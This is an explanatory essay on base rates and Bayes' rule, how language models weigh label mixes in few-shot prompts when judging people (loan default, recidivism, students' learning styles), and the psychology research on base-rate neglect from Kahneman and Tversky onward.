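# How language models use skewed base rates when they judge people from a few examples

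## Base rates, evidence and few-shot prompts

A base rate is the share of a population that has some outcome. If 10 of every 100 people who take out a certain loan fail to repay it, the base rate of default is 10%. A loan officer judging one borrower can use both this rate and the information in the borrower's file, and probability theory specifies how to combine them. Psychologists have found that people often focus on the file and give too little weight to the base rate, an error known as base-rate neglect.

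Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make judgments of the same kind. A user gives the model a short description of a person, perhaps with a few past cases and their outcomes, and gets back a label (repay or default, ill or well) or a probability. One outcome is usually much more common than the other. Most borrowers repay, for example, and most people screened for a disease do not have it. The accuracy of the model's judgments therefore depends a good deal on whether it gives the base rate too much or too little weight.

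*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5 on predicting which credit card clients would default. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) tests models on predicting whether young adult offenders would be rearrested within three years, but warns against any use of its system in sentencing or parole. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes significant research interest in using models for clinical care and child welfare. In hiring, individual recruiters already use models for one-off decisions and recruitment pipelines run them at scale, according to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026).

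### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for combining a base rate with evidence is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to handle in odds. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, a 50% chance is 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is 4 to 1. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

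posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among people with the outcome than among people without it. The posterior odds are the odds of the outcome after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose 10% of a lender's applicants default, and 60% of the defaulters have a missed payment on their record, compared with 15% of the people who repay. The likelihood ratio of a missed payment is then 60/15, or 4. For an applicant with a missed payment, multiplying the prior odds of default, 1 to 9, by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

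Counting applicants shows why that figure is lower than many people expect. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 will default, and 60 of those have a missed payment. The other 900 will repay, and 135 of them have a missed payment. So 195 applicants have a missed payment, and 60 of them, or 31%, will default. A missed payment does make default more likely, but there are so many more repayers that even the small share of them with a missed payment outnumbers the defaulters.

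Now suppose half of all applicants default. The likelihood ratio for a missed payment is still 4, but the prior odds are now 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1. An applicant with the same file now has an 80% chance of defaulting.

A clean record is evidence too. It turns up in 40% of defaulters and 85% of repayers, a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, so it lowers the odds. The four cases come out like this:

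| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a missed payment | 31% | 80% |
| Applicant without one | 5% | 32% |

The odds form is useful because it puts the base rate and the evidence in separate factors. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 10% divides every applicant's odds of default by nine, whatever is in the file. The same change lowers the probability of default by 49 percentage points for the applicant with a missed payment, but by 27 for the other. Statisticians often take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds are a fixed amount for the base rate plus a fixed amount for the evidence.

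One assumption here is that the likelihood ratio stays at 4 when the base rate changes. This is true if the second population has more defaulters of the same kind, but not if the extra defaulters are, say, fraudsters who have never missed a payment, because a missed payment would then be less useful for telling defaulters from non-defaulters.

Real files contain more than one fact, and the likelihood ratios of two facts can be multiplied only if the facts are unrelated among defaulters and also unrelated among repayers. Suppose a credit card at its limit has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying that by the 4 for missed payments gives 12, which would put our applicant's chance of default at 57%. But people who max out a card tend to miss payments, so the second fact partly repeats the first. If the pair has a combined ratio of only 6, the right answer is 40%. The credit records that Datta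 and Prahallad used have 23 features per client, and nobody can work out the likelihood ratio of such a record by hand. It takes a statistical model fitted to a lot of past cases.

### How a language model classifies a person

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. To use the model to classify a person, someone has to describe that person in text and word the prompt so that the next token is the verdict.

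Researchers usually describe each person in plain statements. Chun and colleagues listed 27 facts about each offender in the form "sex is male". In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) turned each US census record into a bulleted list of short sentences. They put a line before the list naming the population the person came from, and a multiple-choice question after it.

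Often the prompt also contains solved cases. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the usual definition of such a "few-shot" prompt. It has some number of examples, each with its answer, followed by one case without an answer. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) do not change, so the model picks up anything it learns from the examples while processing the prompt. A prompt with no examples is "zero-shot". Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's input. Datta and Prahallad used 12, and Chun and colleagues used 30 in one of their prompts.

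For the loan example, a few-shot prompt might look like this:

```
Predict whether each applicant will repay the loan or default.

Age 44, earns $58,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 29, earns $41,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 51, earns $73,000, one missed payment. Outcome: repaid
Age 36, earns $39,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 33, earns $46,000, one missed payment. Outcome: default
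Age 62, earns $35,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 47, earns $64,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 25, earns $37,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 40, earns $81,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 55, earns $52,000, no missed payments. Outcome: repaid
Age 38, earns $49,000, one missed payment. Outcome:
```

The prompt ends just before the verdict. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, took the probability of each class to be the probability the model assigns to its label word as the next word, in this case "repaid" or "default". Other words get a little probability too, so researchers usually rescale. In a made-up example, if "default" has 0.27, "repaid" has 0.63 and other words share the remaining 0.10, the probability of default is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.63), or 30%. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating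 Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, did this with "yes" and "no" for 70 kinds of decision, from parole to small business loans. They then converted the result to log odds, which puts a model's answer on the same scale as Bayes' rule. Cruz and colleagues used the answer letters A and B. They ran each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour an option for its position in the list.

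A second way to get a probability is to have the model write it out as a number, as Datta and Prahallad did. The two methods can give very different results, even for the same model and the same people. When Cruz and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, predict who earned more than $50,000, the probabilities from the answer letters missed the real frequencies by 24 percentage points on average, and the written-out numbers missed by 5.

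Ten examples can teach a model a lot about the format of the answer but very little about the evidence. In the sample prompt, the one defaulter had missed a payment, and so had one of the nine repayers. Taken literally, that gives a likelihood ratio of 9, more than double the true one. If that defaulter had not missed a payment, the ratio would have been zero. A sensible answer therefore has to rely on what the model learned about missed payments and defaults in pre-training, the first phase of training, which uses a huge body of text. This fits the account in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), according to which examples in a prompt mainly activate knowledge from pre-training.

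### Where the base rate comes from

A model needs the base rate as well as the weight of a missed payment. It can get the base rate from a statement in the prompt, the mix of labels among the examples, or its training.

The most direct way to give the model a base rate is to state it in the prompt, for example by opening with "10% of this lender's applicants default". The loan prompt in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this by supplying average statistics from LendingClub, the lender, along with the borrower's credit profile. Naming only the population, as Cruz and colleagues did with their line about US residents in 2018, is weaker because the model would have to recall the rate for that population.

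The sample prompt above gives no explicit base rate, but a reader who takes its nine repaid loans and one default as a fair sample will infer a default rate of 10%. Whether the sample is fair depends on who picked the examples and how. Even a random sample this small is noisy. If 10% of a population defaults, about 35% of random ten-person samples will contain no defaulters, and about 26% will contain two or more.

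Many prompts do not use randomly drawn examples. Datta and Prahallad chose six defaulters and six non-defaulters as examples for a set of clients of whom 22.1% defaulted. This design is common because it represents both labels equally. But a model that took the even split as the base rate would put every client's odds of default about three and a half times too high. Whether a model should follow the label mix therefore depends on how the examples were chosen, which the prompt often leaves out. Machine-learning researchers have mostly treated this tendency as a fault, which they call "majority label bias".

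The remaining possible source of base rates is training. The public internet, much of which may be in a model's training data, contains statistics on loan defaults, disease prevalence and crime, as well as many stories about them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) singles out recidivism as an outcome that training data probably covers, because researchers have studied it so much. That is probably right, but general information about recidivism is far from enough to establish the rate in one particular court. In that paper's data, the model's predictions explained nothing about reoffending beyond what the defendants' recorded characteristics and a conventional statistical model already explained.

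Training also leaves models with a preference that can be mistaken for a base rate. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured label words that are common in ordinary text. On a task with 14 equally frequent categories, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". A model might similarly favour "repaid" or "default" because of how often the word occurs in text rather than how often people repay.

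These sources can contradict one another. A prompt might state a base rate of 10% but contain examples with a rate of 50%, while the model's training suggests 3%. The right base rate is that of the target population, the people about whom someone will actually make decisions. Bayes' rule can't determine which rate to use, because it takes the prior odds as given.

### From a probability to a decision

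To decide on a loan, a lender has to turn a probability such as 69% into a yes or a no. The decision threshold is the probability above which a case gets the positive label, which is "default" in this example. If nobody chooses a threshold, it is 50%, because the model gives the more likely label.

Fifty percent is the right threshold when both kinds of error cost the same. Usually they don't. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: pick the label with the lowest expected cost. Say that lending to someone who defaults costs the lender L, that turning away someone who would have repaid costs R, and that the applicant's probability of default is p. Lending then costs p × L on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × R. Refusing is cheaper when

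p > R / (R + L)

If a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold for refusing a loan is a default risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Medical researchers use the same arithmetic, sometimes working back from the threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

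A lender with a 20% threshold refuses the applicant with the missed payment (31%) and lends to the one without (5%). A lender with a 50% threshold lends to both. Their thresholds differ because their costs differ, not because either has made a mistake about probability.

A wrong base rate causes a different problem. Suppose the lender with the 20% threshold uses a base rate of 50% when the true rate is 10%. Its estimates for the two applicants are then 80% and 32%, both above the threshold, so it refuses both. If the lender knows about the discrepancy, it can correct the odds, or keep the probabilities and raise the threshold from 20% to 69%. Either change puts the two applicants on opposite sides of the threshold again, as they should be. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a threshold of this sort for clinical decisions, using one formula that accounts for both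 the base-rate correction and how serious each kind of error is.

A label alone is therefore hard to interpret. A model that outputs "default" for the applicant with the missed payment may have estimated the probability at 31% and counted a bad loan as a worse error than a wrongly rejected applicant, or it may have estimated 80% and counted the two errors equally. Only the second case involves a mistake about the base rate.

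## What counts as neglecting or overweighting a base rate

A single answer, even a probability, rarely shows whether a judge (a person or a model) has used the base rate properly. The applicant with a missed payment has a 31% chance of default when the base rate is 10%. If a judge says 50%, they may have given the base rate too little weight, or they may have used it perfectly but thought missed payments were nine times as common among defaulters as among repayers, when the true figure is four. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) point out in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* that it is mathematically impossible to separate these two mistakes with only one prior and one piece of evidence.

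A model neglects a base rate if its judgment changes less than Bayes' rule requires when the base rate changes, and overweights it if its judgment changes more. Researchers can test for either by changing the base rate and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

Because the definitions are about how judgments change with the base rate, a judge can neglect base rates and still give excellent answers. For example, a lender might assume a 10% default rate everywhere. Where 10% is the true rate, its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the applicants it gives a 30% chance of default do default. The neglect would show only when the lender moved to a population with a different rate, so good calibration on one dataset is no evidence against neglect. Moreo (2025) makes the general point in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier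 Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is specific to one population and is unlikely to hold in another.

### The odds-ratio test

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave two groups of people the same personality sketches and asked for the probability that each sketch described an engineer. They told the first group that the sketches came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the second that the set held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The correct odds that a sketch describes an engineer are 70/30 times the sketch's likelihood ratio in the first group and 30/70 times the same ratio in the second. Nobody knew the likelihood ratio of any sketch, but it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's, so for every sketch the odds should be 5.44 times as high in the first group as in the second.

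*Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the test to models with base rates of 25% and 75%. The prior odds are then 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, so the posterior odds should rise ninefold. Here are the correct answers for four imaginary descriptions:

| Likelihood ratio of the description | Base rate 25% | Base rate 75% | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 8% | 43% | 9-fold |
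| 1 | 25% | 75% | 9-fold |
| 4 | 57% | 92% | 9-fold |
| 20 | 87% | 98% | 9-fold |

A judge whose odds don't rise at all is ignoring the base rate. A rise between one- and ninefold is partial neglect, and anything above ninefold is overweighting. Percentage points are a poor guide, since the correct gap is 50 points in the second row and only 11 in the last. As the last row shows, the test is also fragile near 100%, because rounding 98% up to 99% doubles the odds. It is therefore better to use descriptions that leave some real doubt.

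Averaging answers across judges can also make correct reasoning look like severe base-rate neglect. Suppose two judges follow Bayes' rule exactly, but one gives a description a likelihood ratio of 9 and the other gives it 1/9. At a base rate of 25% they answer 75% and 4%, which averages to 39%. At a base rate of 75% they answer 96% and 25%, which averages to 61%. The odds of the averages rise only 2.4-fold, although each judge's own odds rise 9-fold. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) avoids this by calculating what each person in one group should have answered under the other base rate, and averaging only afterwards. Anyone who averages a model's answers over several wordings of a prompt faces the same problem.

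A judge who doubts the stated base rate can seem to neglect it, as Howe and colleagues warn. A formula in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which is about how language models weigh statements against evidence, shows how large this effect can be. If a reader thinks a statement is right with probability r and would otherwise guess 50%, then a stated rate of s should lead them to expect a rate of r × s + (1 − r)/2. With 80% trust, a stated 25% becomes 30% and a stated 75% becomes 70%. Raising the stated rate from 25% to 75% should then multiply the reader's odds by 5.4, and a researcher expecting a ninefold rise would record neglect where there was only mild scepticism. Researchers can check for this by asking about a person of whom the judge knows nothing, as Kahneman and Tversky did. If the stated rate is 25%, the sceptic answers 30% and someone who accepts the rate answers 25%.

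That check doesn't cover every doubt, because the judge may accept the rate for the population and still question whether this person was picked from it at random. A stated base rate is relevant only if the case was drawn at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party, where national figures on professions are not much help because the dean didn't pick the guests at random. They also note that the sketches in the earlier experiments were presented as random draws but had been written to fit stereotypes. When they let people draw the sketches from an urn themselves, their index of base-rate use, where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is Bayes' rule, rose from 0.35 to 0.63. They use "neglect" to describe what people do, and "fallacy" only when they also mean that people were wrong to do it. The distinction is worth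 keeping for models too, because a reasonable reader could discount a base rate given in a prompt without any account of how the person was picked.

### The regression test

When researchers know the likelihood ratio, they can measure the use of the base rate and the use of the evidence together:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

A judge follows Bayes' rule when a, the weight on the base rate, and b, the weight on the evidence, are both 1. The judge neglects the base rate if a is below 1 and overweights it if a is above 1. The same thresholds apply to b and the evidence.

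Grether (1980) introduced this regression in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, and economists have used it ever since. He designed the paper's experiment to avoid flaws he saw in the psychologists' evidence. Personality sketches have no known likelihood ratio, so he used random draws from containers whose contents people knew, which meant the ratio could be calculated. Two-thirds of the balls in one container were of a certain type, compared with half in the other. Getting four balls of that type in six draws is 1.4 times as likely with the first container as with the second.

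The two tests are closely related, because changing the base rate from 25% to 75% multiplies the judge's odds by 9 to the power a. A judge whose odds rise threefold therefore has an a of 0.5. For the applicant with the missed payment, whose correct probability is 31%, an a of 0.5 gives 57% and an a of 1.5 gives 13%. Neglect makes rare outcomes look too likely and common ones too unlikely. It can even put the judge's answer below the base rate when the evidence supports the outcome. For example, a base rate of 90%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour and an a of 0.6 give an answer of 85%.

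A judge can neglect the base rate without overweighting the evidence. a and b vary separately, and a judge with both below 1 underweights both the base rate and the evidence. People commonly confuse neglecting the base rate with overweighting the evidence because they often describe base-rate neglect as relying on the evidence *instead of* the base rate.

The equation also needs a constant, for judges who lean towards one label regardless of what they read. GPT-3's bias towards the word "book" over "artist" is an example. If a model triples the odds of default for everybody, its answers are all wrong, but its odds still rise ninefold when the base rate goes from 25% to 75%, so its a is 1 and only its constant is wrong. A researcher who tests only one base rate can't tell this kind of bias from a misused base rate.

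*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test, which measured how much weight a model keeps on its initial view when a user or a software tool supplies an answer to an arithmetic problem. On the same log-odds scale, that weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, whereas Bayes' rule requires 1. This looks a lot like neglect, but the prior is the model's own confidence in various answers rather than a fact about a population, so I would hesitate to apply the numbers to loans or diagnoses.

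### When the base rate comes from examples

A few-shot prompt may not state a base rate, so researchers vary the mix of labels in its examples instead. They might write prompts with one, three, five, seven or nine defaulters among ten examples, run the same applicants through each, and plot the share of applicants predicted to default against the share of defaulters in the examples. A flat line means the mix has no effect. A slope of 1 means the two shares rise point for point, but that isn't necessarily the correct slope, so a lower one doesn't necessarily show neglect, nor a higher one majority label bias.

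The correct slope is usually something else, though, and it depends on facts that the plot doesn't contain.

Someone who starts out considering every default rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, and then sees one default in ten cases, should estimate a 17% chance that the next case defaults, not 10%, because ten examples are not much information. The standard result, which *Same Answer, Different Future* derives as a special case, is that after k defaults in n cases the probability that the next case defaults is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 2/12. The slope of this estimate against the observed rate is n/(n + 2), or 0.83 for ten examples.

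Most readers know more about loans than this. Suppose a reader has background knowledge equivalent to 50 earlier cases, five of them defaults. Seeing one default in ten examples leaves the estimate at 6/60, or 10%, and seeing five in ten raises it only to 10/60, or 17%. This reader's slope is 0.17. This reader and the previous one both follow Bayes' rule, but their slopes differ by a factor of five because they started with different amounts of knowledge. Howe and colleagues give a similar example, in which two reasoners both expect a third of the balls in an urn to be red. One thinks the urn is nearly all one colour, and the other expects a mixture. After a single red ball, the first reasoner's estimate rises above 70% and the second's rises to 43%. To say what slope a model *should* have, a researcher would need to know how firmly training had already fixed the model's estimate of the rate,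 which the plot doesn't show.

The evidence about each applicant flattens the line further. Suppose a reader uses the mix as their base rate, and the loan figures from earlier apply to a population where 10% really default. With a 10% mix, the reader's average probability of default is 10%. With a 50% mix it is 41%, because most of these applicants have clean records, which lower the estimates. The slope is therefore 0.78, even though the reader adopts the mix completely.

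All of this assumes that the examples are sampled, meaning drawn at random from the target population. Often they are arranged instead, meaning that the prompt's author decided how many of each label to include. An arranged mix carries no information about the population, so the correct slope is zero, and a model that follows the mix even slightly is making an error. With sampled examples, a slope of zero can itself be an error, because the model may be ignoring the best information it has.

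Arranged examples are still useful for learning about the evidence. If an author randomly picks six defaulters and six repayers, the prompt gives a rough idea of how the two groups differ, and hence of the likelihood ratio. This assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same when the base rate changes, as it does in what Moreo and other machine-learning researchers call label shift.

A reader can sometimes guess whether a prompt's examples were drawn at random. A random draw of twelve of Datta and Prahallad's credit card clients would match the even split in their prompt only about 2% of the time, so a reader who knows roughly how often people default should suspect that someone arranged the split. Models may not draw the same inference. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that they, much like people, overlook how a sample was produced, but its example of base-rate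 neglect, about music recommendations, is hypothetical.

The prompt should say how the examples were chosen, or the experiment can't show whether the model gave their base rate too much or too little weight. Better still, the researcher can run the same examples twice, describing them once as a random sample and once as a hand-picked set. A sensible model's judgments should reflect the proportions of each kind of person in the first run and ignore them in the second.

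### Probabilities and labels

Many studies of few-shot prompts record only the label, which can change abruptly when the underlying probability changes only slightly. A reader who takes the mix at face value might label an applicant "default" whenever default is more likely than not. With the loan figures, this reader labels nobody a defaulter when the mix is below 20%, everyone with a missed payment when it is between 20% and 68%, and every applicant when it is above 68%. The share of "default" labels jumps from 0% to about 20% at the first threshold, then to 100% at the second. Someone who measured the slope around the second jump would report extreme overweighting, although the reader's probabilities are exactly what the assumed base rate requires.

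Psychologists know a version of this as the difference between maximising and matching. In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian describes two targets, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. Maximising, or always choosing the first target, is right 70% of the time, while matching, or choosing it 70% of the time, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). People and animals often match, even though it earns them fewer rewards. On the plot from the last section, a matcher would have a slope of 1 and appear to use the base rate correctly, while a maximiser would appear to overweight it heavily.

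In November 2024, Zaroukian gave GPT-4o mini the results of 100 coin flips or 100 draws from a bag, split 70 to 30. When asked for the next outcome, the model nearly always gave the majority one. When asked for the next ten, it gave the majority outcome 81% of the time for coins and 84% for balls, which falls between matching (70%) and maximising (100%). The single predictions reveal very little about how the model used the 70% rate, since a judge who put the chance at 55% would give the same answer as one who put it at 95%.

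When the evidence is weak, always giving the majority label can be the most accurate strategy. The minority label is more likely to be correct only if the likelihood ratio in its favour is larger than the odds against it. If the majority is three times as large as the minority, a description has to be more than three times as common in the minority as in the majority to justify the minority label. A judge who never sees such a description should always give the majority label, and will be wrong about every minority member, just as a judge who acts on a calibrated 60% will be wrong 40% of the time.

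Researchers who dislike this result often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on the majority and its accuracy on the minority. A judge that always gives the majority label scores 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy is good for testing whether a judge can tell the two groups apart at all. But with a three-to-one majority, an error about a minority member lowers it three times as much as an error about a majority member. To maximize it, a judge should give the minority label whenever that label is more than 25% likely, instead of the 50% that is best for plain accuracy. A judge aiming for plain accuracy will therefore score badly on balanced accuracy without having misused the base rate.

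### A worked case: guessing students' learning styles

*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues* (Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb, October 2026) shows how hard it can be to diagnose overweighting from labels. Undergraduates worked through an open-ended problem with a chatbot and filled in a questionnaire about how they prefer to learn. The researchers then asked two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to infer the questionnaire result from the conversation. Of the 153 students they kept, 114 (74.5%) were "sensing", which roughly means they prefer concrete facts, and 39 were "intuitive", which roughly means they prefer abstract ideas.

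The few-shot prompt had 60 examples, randomly sampled from the other students in the same study. They are therefore close to sampled examples in the sense above, though the researchers also checked that each style was represented as evenly as the underlying distribution allowed, which leaves some doubt about the exact mix. The results for GPT-4o were:

| | Sensing students correct | Intuitive students correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
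|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 96 of 114 | 11 of 39 | 70% | 56% |
| 60 examples | 112 of 114 | 0 of 39 | 73% | 49% |
| Always answering "sensing" | 114 of 114 | 0 of 39 | 74.5% | 50% |

With the examples in the prompt, the model identified none of the intuitive students. Zamanifard and colleagues conclude that the examples made it depend more on the majority class. This clearly describes the labels accurately, and missing every intuitive student is a serious failure for a tutoring system that is supposed to adapt to individual students.

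This doesn't mean that the model overweighted the base rate. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o called 29 students intuitive, but only 11 of them were, so it would have been right more often if it had called all 29 sensing. It labeled 28% of the intuitive students and 16% of the sensing students "intuitive", a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Because there were 114 sensing students and 39 intuitive ones, the ratio would have to exceed 2.9 for a student given that label to be more likely intuitive than sensing. Gemini, also without examples, called 12 students intuitive, and only 5 of them were.

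If these conversations contain as little information as the labels suggest, a judge who knew the exact probabilities and wanted to be right as often as possible would have answered "sensing" nearly every time, as GPT-4o did. The evidence for this is weak, since 11 out of 29 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 56%, and a few of the 29 conversations may have been much more informative than the rest. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that GPT-4o overweighted the base rate, and the labels are not enough to show that it did.

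The base rate alone does not explain the results on the study's other two scales. On the scale from "sequential" to "global" learners, 98 students were sequential and 55 global. Adding examples barely changed how many students GPT-4o called sequential (132 before, 134 after), yet its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. Its use of the base rate is very unlikely to have caused that drop. The model got worse at telling which students were global, which is a problem with the evidence. On the scale from "active" to "reflective", the students split almost evenly, 80 to 73, so there was almost no majority to follow. Without examples, GPT-4o still called 80% of them reflective, and Gemini called 97% of them active. The constant in the regression picks up leans like these, and a lean towards "sensing" may account for some of the main result as well.

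Probabilities would have been much more informative than labels here. An intuitive student given a 45% chance of being intuitive and one given a 2% chance are both labeled "sensing", but only the 2% would point to a serious problem. Zamanifard and colleagues first asked for numerical scores, but found them unstable and switched to labels. They also didn't deliberately vary the mix of examples, so we can't calculate a slope for how the model's answers change with that mix. A follow-up could have the model judge the same conversations with 15, 30 and 45 sensing students among the 60 examples, tell it each time how the examples were chosen, and record the probability of each label.

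## What people do with base rates

The idea that people ignore base rates is well known largely because of a 1973 experiment about engineers and lawyers. Later work has confirmed that people give base rates too little weight, but the size of this error varies a great deal between tasks and between people.

### Engineers and lawyers

The odds-ratio test in the last section comes from that experiment. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that the sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that they described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Each person judged five sketches. One was of Jack, a 45-year-old who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles and had no interest in politics.

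The group with 30 engineers gave an average answer of 50%, and the group with 70 gave 55%. The odds rose about 1.2-fold instead of 5.44-fold. People had clearly taken in the numbers, because when the question was about a man drawn from the hundred with no sketch at all, they answered 30% and 70%, exactly as they should. But almost any sketch was enough to make them drop those figures. Kahneman and Tversky wrote one about a man called Dick, able, motivated and well liked, that was meant to reveal nothing about his profession. The right answers for Dick are still 30% and 70%, since his description has a likelihood ratio of 1. The median answer in both groups was 50%. (Some people may have meant "no idea" by that rather than an even chance.)

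Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much that person resembles its typical member, which they called representativeness. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, edited by Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, gives the example of Steve, who may be a librarian or a farmer. Farmers far outnumber librarians, but that doesn't make Steve resemble a farmer any more, so someone who judges probability by resemblance doesn't take the base rate into account.

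They tested this with a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, rather mechanical student with a taste for science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to their typical students. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that the humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though it came from projective tests, such as inkblot tests, which they expected to pick out the right field only 23% of the time. With such weak evidence, they should have given more weight to the base rates.

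*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent check on the engineer problem. It gave the problem to 2,058 Americans, recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Those who read that 30 of the 100 people were engineers put the chance that the person described was an engineer at 52% on average. Those who read that 70 were engineers put it at 68%, which roughly doubles the odds. The difference appeared again when the same people answered a second time some weeks later.

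Both studies found that people partly neglect the base rate, which made a small, statistically significant difference even in 1973. Toubia and colleagues count their result as a failure to replicate, the only one among their eleven comparisons between groups, because they took the 1973 finding to be that the base rate makes no difference. Putting the averages into the regression from the last section gives a weight on the base rate, a, of about 0.1 in 1973 and 0.4 in 2025, where 1 is correct. The studies differ in too many ways to say why the weight was higher in 2025. For example, the people in 1973 judged five sketches in a row, while the Americans in 2025 answered a single question.

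### Differences between people

Two very different populations could produce averages of about 52% and 68%. Suppose the sketch is 1.5 times as common among engineers as among lawyers. If everybody gives the base rate a weight of 0.4, everybody answers 52% in one version and 68% in the other. If instead 60% of people ignore the base rate and the other 40% follow Bayes' rule, the averages are 52% and 67%.

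In word problems with explicit numbers, few people seem to show the mild base-rate neglect that the average suggests. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, noticed that nearly all the evidence came from problems about rare conditions and accurate tests, so they tried a much wider range of numbers and analysed each person separately. They found neglect across the range, but people fell into two clusters, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that almost entirely accounted for it.

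Bayes' rule fitted the second cluster best, and a linear-additive model best described the first. In that model, a person gives each piece of information a weight and adds the results, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10%, and a test is positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Someone who gives the 80% a weight of 0.8 and the base rate a weight of 0.2 estimates a 66% chance that a person who tests positive is sick. If the base rate doubles to 20%, this estimate rises only to 68%, while the correct answer rises from 31% to 50%. In *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) proposed presenting the numbers as logarithms, so that adding them is correct.

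Researchers can't use the original engineer problem to sort individuals this way, because they don't know what likelihood ratio each person had in mind. In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023) asked 80 students in Lisbon to estimate what percentage of engineers, and of lawyers, enjoyed science fiction and writing code. They then chose the base rate for each student so that the correct answer was 25%, 50% or 75%. For instance, a student who had said 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers might read about a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers, which makes the correct answer 25%.

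The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%. These are good results for this literature, perhaps partly because each question reminded the students of their own estimates. The mean answer was too high where the right answer was 25% and too low where it was 75%, and Ferreira and colleagues interpret this as underweighting the base rate. I'm somewhat cautious about that interpretation, because guesses scattered around the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, and the typical answer was off by 20 percentage points.

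Ferreira and colleagues also point out a problem with earlier studies. People tended either to answer from the sketch alone or to repeat the base rate. Researchers often scored repeating the base rate as the rational answer, but people who do so ignore the evidence in the sketch.

### Why people set a base rate aside

Representativeness can't explain every case of neglect, because people also neglect base rates in problems that don't involve resemblance to a type. The standard example is the cab problem. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

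Of every 100 cabs the witness might see, 15 are Green, and the witness calls 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness calls 17 of those Green. So only 12 of the 29 "Green" reports, or 41%, are right. Bar-Hillel (1977) gave people this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, and their median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Only about one in ten gave an answer near 41%. Changing the order of the facts or swapping the colours made no difference.

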